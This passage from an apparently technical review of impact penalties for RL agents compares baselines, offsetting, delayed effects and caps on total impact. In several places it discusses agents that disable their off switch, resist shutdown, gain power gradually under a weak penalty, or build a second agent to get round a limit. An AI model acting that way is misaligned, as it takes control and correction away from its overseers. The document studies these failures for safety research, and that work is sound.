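For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a measure would have little need for an impact penalty, so the experiments don't show that a designer could find a working λ in practice. They are still good evidence about which combinations create bad incentives.

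Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reached similar results with a method called attainable utility preservation. Its penalty for action a in state s is

λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and the sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The researchers generated these goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The idea is that an action that damages the world usually changes the agent's ability to do many unrelated things.

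The agent achieved the best outcome in all five test tasks when its penalty used the stepwise baseline and a simulation of what happens next. With the inaction baseline, it rescued the vase and then put it back. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. An agent with no impact penalty had no reason to put the vase back, so the penalty caused the offsetting.

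Another version penalized only losses of ability. That agent disabled its off switch, because staying on was an unpenalized gain compared with shutting down.

### Offsetting that a designer wants

These results made the stepwise baseline the standard choice, but the 2020 paper argues against it with an example. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door, which takes an extra step.

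Under the inaction baseline, the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase unless it closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline with look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. From then on, the vase would break anyway if the agent did nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If Δ penalizes changes in both directions, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break.

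In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a car that accelerates towards its destination with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car is moving, doing nothing carries it into the pedestrian. The collision is then part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. In a comment on the post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong says the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. In the door example, it penalizes the agent for the same broken vase at one step but not at the next.

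Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why the door and the conveyor belt call for opposite behaviour. The purpose of the rescue is to keep the vase unbroken, so undoing the rescue is bad. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so closing it afterwards is good. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two kinds.

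The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline together with a task reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. Suppose the agent on the conveyor belt earns 5 for every step with the vase safe, instead of 50 once. Breaking the vase would save a penalty of 2 per step and lose a reward of 5, so the agent keeps it safe. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in the states where it collects that reward.
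- Many tasks have no single state in which they are done.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

The recommendation is also based mainly on the door argument. The gridworlds in the 2020 paper tested for interference and for side effects such as trapped boxes, but none included a delayed effect like the open door.

Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. On the conveyor belt, the comparison world would restart with the vase already safe, so breaking it would bring a penalty. On the way to the shop, no reward arrives until the end, so the comparison world still has a closed door and an intact vase. This handles both examples correctly, but it only suits tasks with rare rewards. If the agent earned a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline. Restarting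 also means that once a reward arrives, the agent is no longer penalized for damage it did along the way.

Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a memory of intermediate length in their review, *Low-impact agency*. They argue that undoing recent changes is often desirable and seldom very harmful, whereas undoing old ones can be dangerous because people may have made plans around them. A baseline that branches off at the start of a limited window would encourage the agent to undo only recent changes. It would still miss harm that appears after the window ends.

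Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a map of what causes what. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. Somebody would have to supply the graph, and it is unclear how the idea would apply to tasks without a distinct goal. They regard offsetting as unsolved. That seems right, because each proposal needs information about the task that the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

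### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. The 2018 paper points out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the penalty compares the outcome with a crash that would spill the coffee too.

The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with the driver letting go of the wheel at that moment. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but someone has to write such a default for each task.

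Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline because small actions have large, unpredictable effects. If walking across a room eventually changes the weather, every movement makes the world very different from the baseline. The agent then does nothing if λ is high, while a low λ may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range in between may be narrow. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories. Walking across a room changes next month's weather but hardly changes the chance of a storm. In 2021 they knew of no working version of this idea.

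### Charging for delayed effects

A stepwise penalty has to count a delayed effect at the step when the agent causes it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and after that its fall is part of the baseline.

The standard remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates doing nothing from the state after its action, does the same from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. The vase hits the ground in the first future and stays in the building in the second. This method requires a good model of the world. It can also misjudge actions that are safe only as part of a sequence. If the agent jumps, for instance, the simulation assumes it will do nothing to prepare for landing.

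Turner and colleagues give an example in which a one-step comparison greatly understates an action's effect. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. They calculate that disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, while doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although the action lets the agent run indefinitely instead of shutting down. A longer rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing includes the shutdown, so the penalty is much larger.

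### Can many small impacts add up to a large one?

A stepwise penalty keeps no running total, but splitting a large change into small ones doesn't necessarily reduce the total penalty. Suppose that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and let V be the agent's ability to achieve some goal. If the penalty at each step is |V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)|, with no discount, the penalties add up to at least |V(s_T) − V(s_0)|, the size of the overall change. A thousand small changes in the same direction receive the same total penalty as one large change of the same total size.

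Attainable utility preservation breaks this rule when it scales each penalty by dividing it by the agent's current ability, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful. Doubling that ability in one step incurs a penalty of λ × 1, while raising it by 1% at a time takes 70 steps and incurs a total penalty of λ × 0.70. The reverse holds for losses, where halving the ability in one step incurs a penalty of λ × 0.5 and doing so 1% at a time incurs about λ × 0.69. The scaled penalty is therefore too small for gradual gains in power, which are among the changes that worry researchers most. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), written by the method's inventor, presents it as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

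Even an unscaled penalty doesn't limit the total side effects. Like a fixed Lagrange multiplier, it subtracts the same amount of reward for each further unit, so an agent that gains slightly more reward from each small change than it loses to the penalty will keep making changes for as long as it can. The penalty also misses effects that appear only after a rollout ends, so an agent could cause any number of them.

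The early gridworlds can't show how much this matters, because most offer the agent only one side effect to cause or avoid. SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, is a better test because its agents build or remove patterns of cells and may disrupt others nearby. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) scores an agent's side effects relative to the most it could have caused in a level. Simple impact penalties almost always lowered task performance there, and in one task even mild penalties kept the agent from finding the exit and made it no safer. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later scaled attainable utility preservation to such environments, using a single random goal and adding only modest overhead. No experiment seems to have rewarded an agent for many small changes and checked whether their total effect stays acceptable.

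### What a cap on total impact would need

Before setting a cap on impact, a designer has to decide whether repairs cancel damage. Suppose a robot moves ten objects by one unit each and then puts eight of them back. Its net impact is 2 and its gross impact is 18, so a cap of 5 would allow this if it applied to net impact but not if it applied to gross impact.

A net cap uses the inaction baseline as its record and limits the distance between that baseline and the real world. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose a penalty with a similar property and prove that its total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the penalty at each step is the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, so the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with the potential of Yu and colleagues. Splitting a change into small steps therefore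 does not reduce the total penalty.

However, an agent can still gain by offsetting. On the conveyor belt, ignoring discounting, an agent with a penalty of 2 on its final distance from the inaction baseline earns 48 by saving the vase and 50 by saving and then breaking it. The gain from breaking it is therefore 2, down from 26. The penalty also can't cap anything unless it is made a strict limit.

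For a gross cap, the record is a running total of the stepwise penalties, and the agent can track its remaining budget as in Sauté RL. Breaking the saved vase would use more of the budget, so the agent has no reason to do it. But if the measure counts every change, closing the door would use budget too. Exempting repairs would solve this if the designer can tell a repair from an undone task, which is the same difficulty as before.

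Either cap needs a fixed unit. It also needs a record that carries over between tasks, or the agent could cause a little damage in each of a thousand tasks without reaching the cap. For delayed effects, the agent could reserve the predicted impact before acting, as Khan's program reserved the estimated cost of a call.

The record must also cover any helpers. Naiff and Goel review an argument by Armstrong that an agent can get around a limit on its power by building a second agent, whose abilities the penalty doesn't count. This is the same loophole as splitting requests among several accounts. Measuring the state of the world instead of what one agent can do would close it.

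### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has added little to the dispute about baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) discusses inaction baselines and cites side-effect research from 2017 to 2020. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, which are that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for a single action and that doing nothing carries no penalty.

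Newer work mostly applies impact penalties to language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight on such a penalty after each recorded loss. This controls the long-run rate of losses but is less suited to preventing rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one another sometimes harm an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers could identify the harm directly, so this penalty didn't depend on a general measure of impact.

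They also tried an automatic check that told the agents about errors their earlier edits had caused. The results suggest that this feedback helped agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely. The check reports a delayed effect after it has happened, whereas a rollout has to predict it. The report is useful only if the agent can still repair the damage or avoid repeating it.
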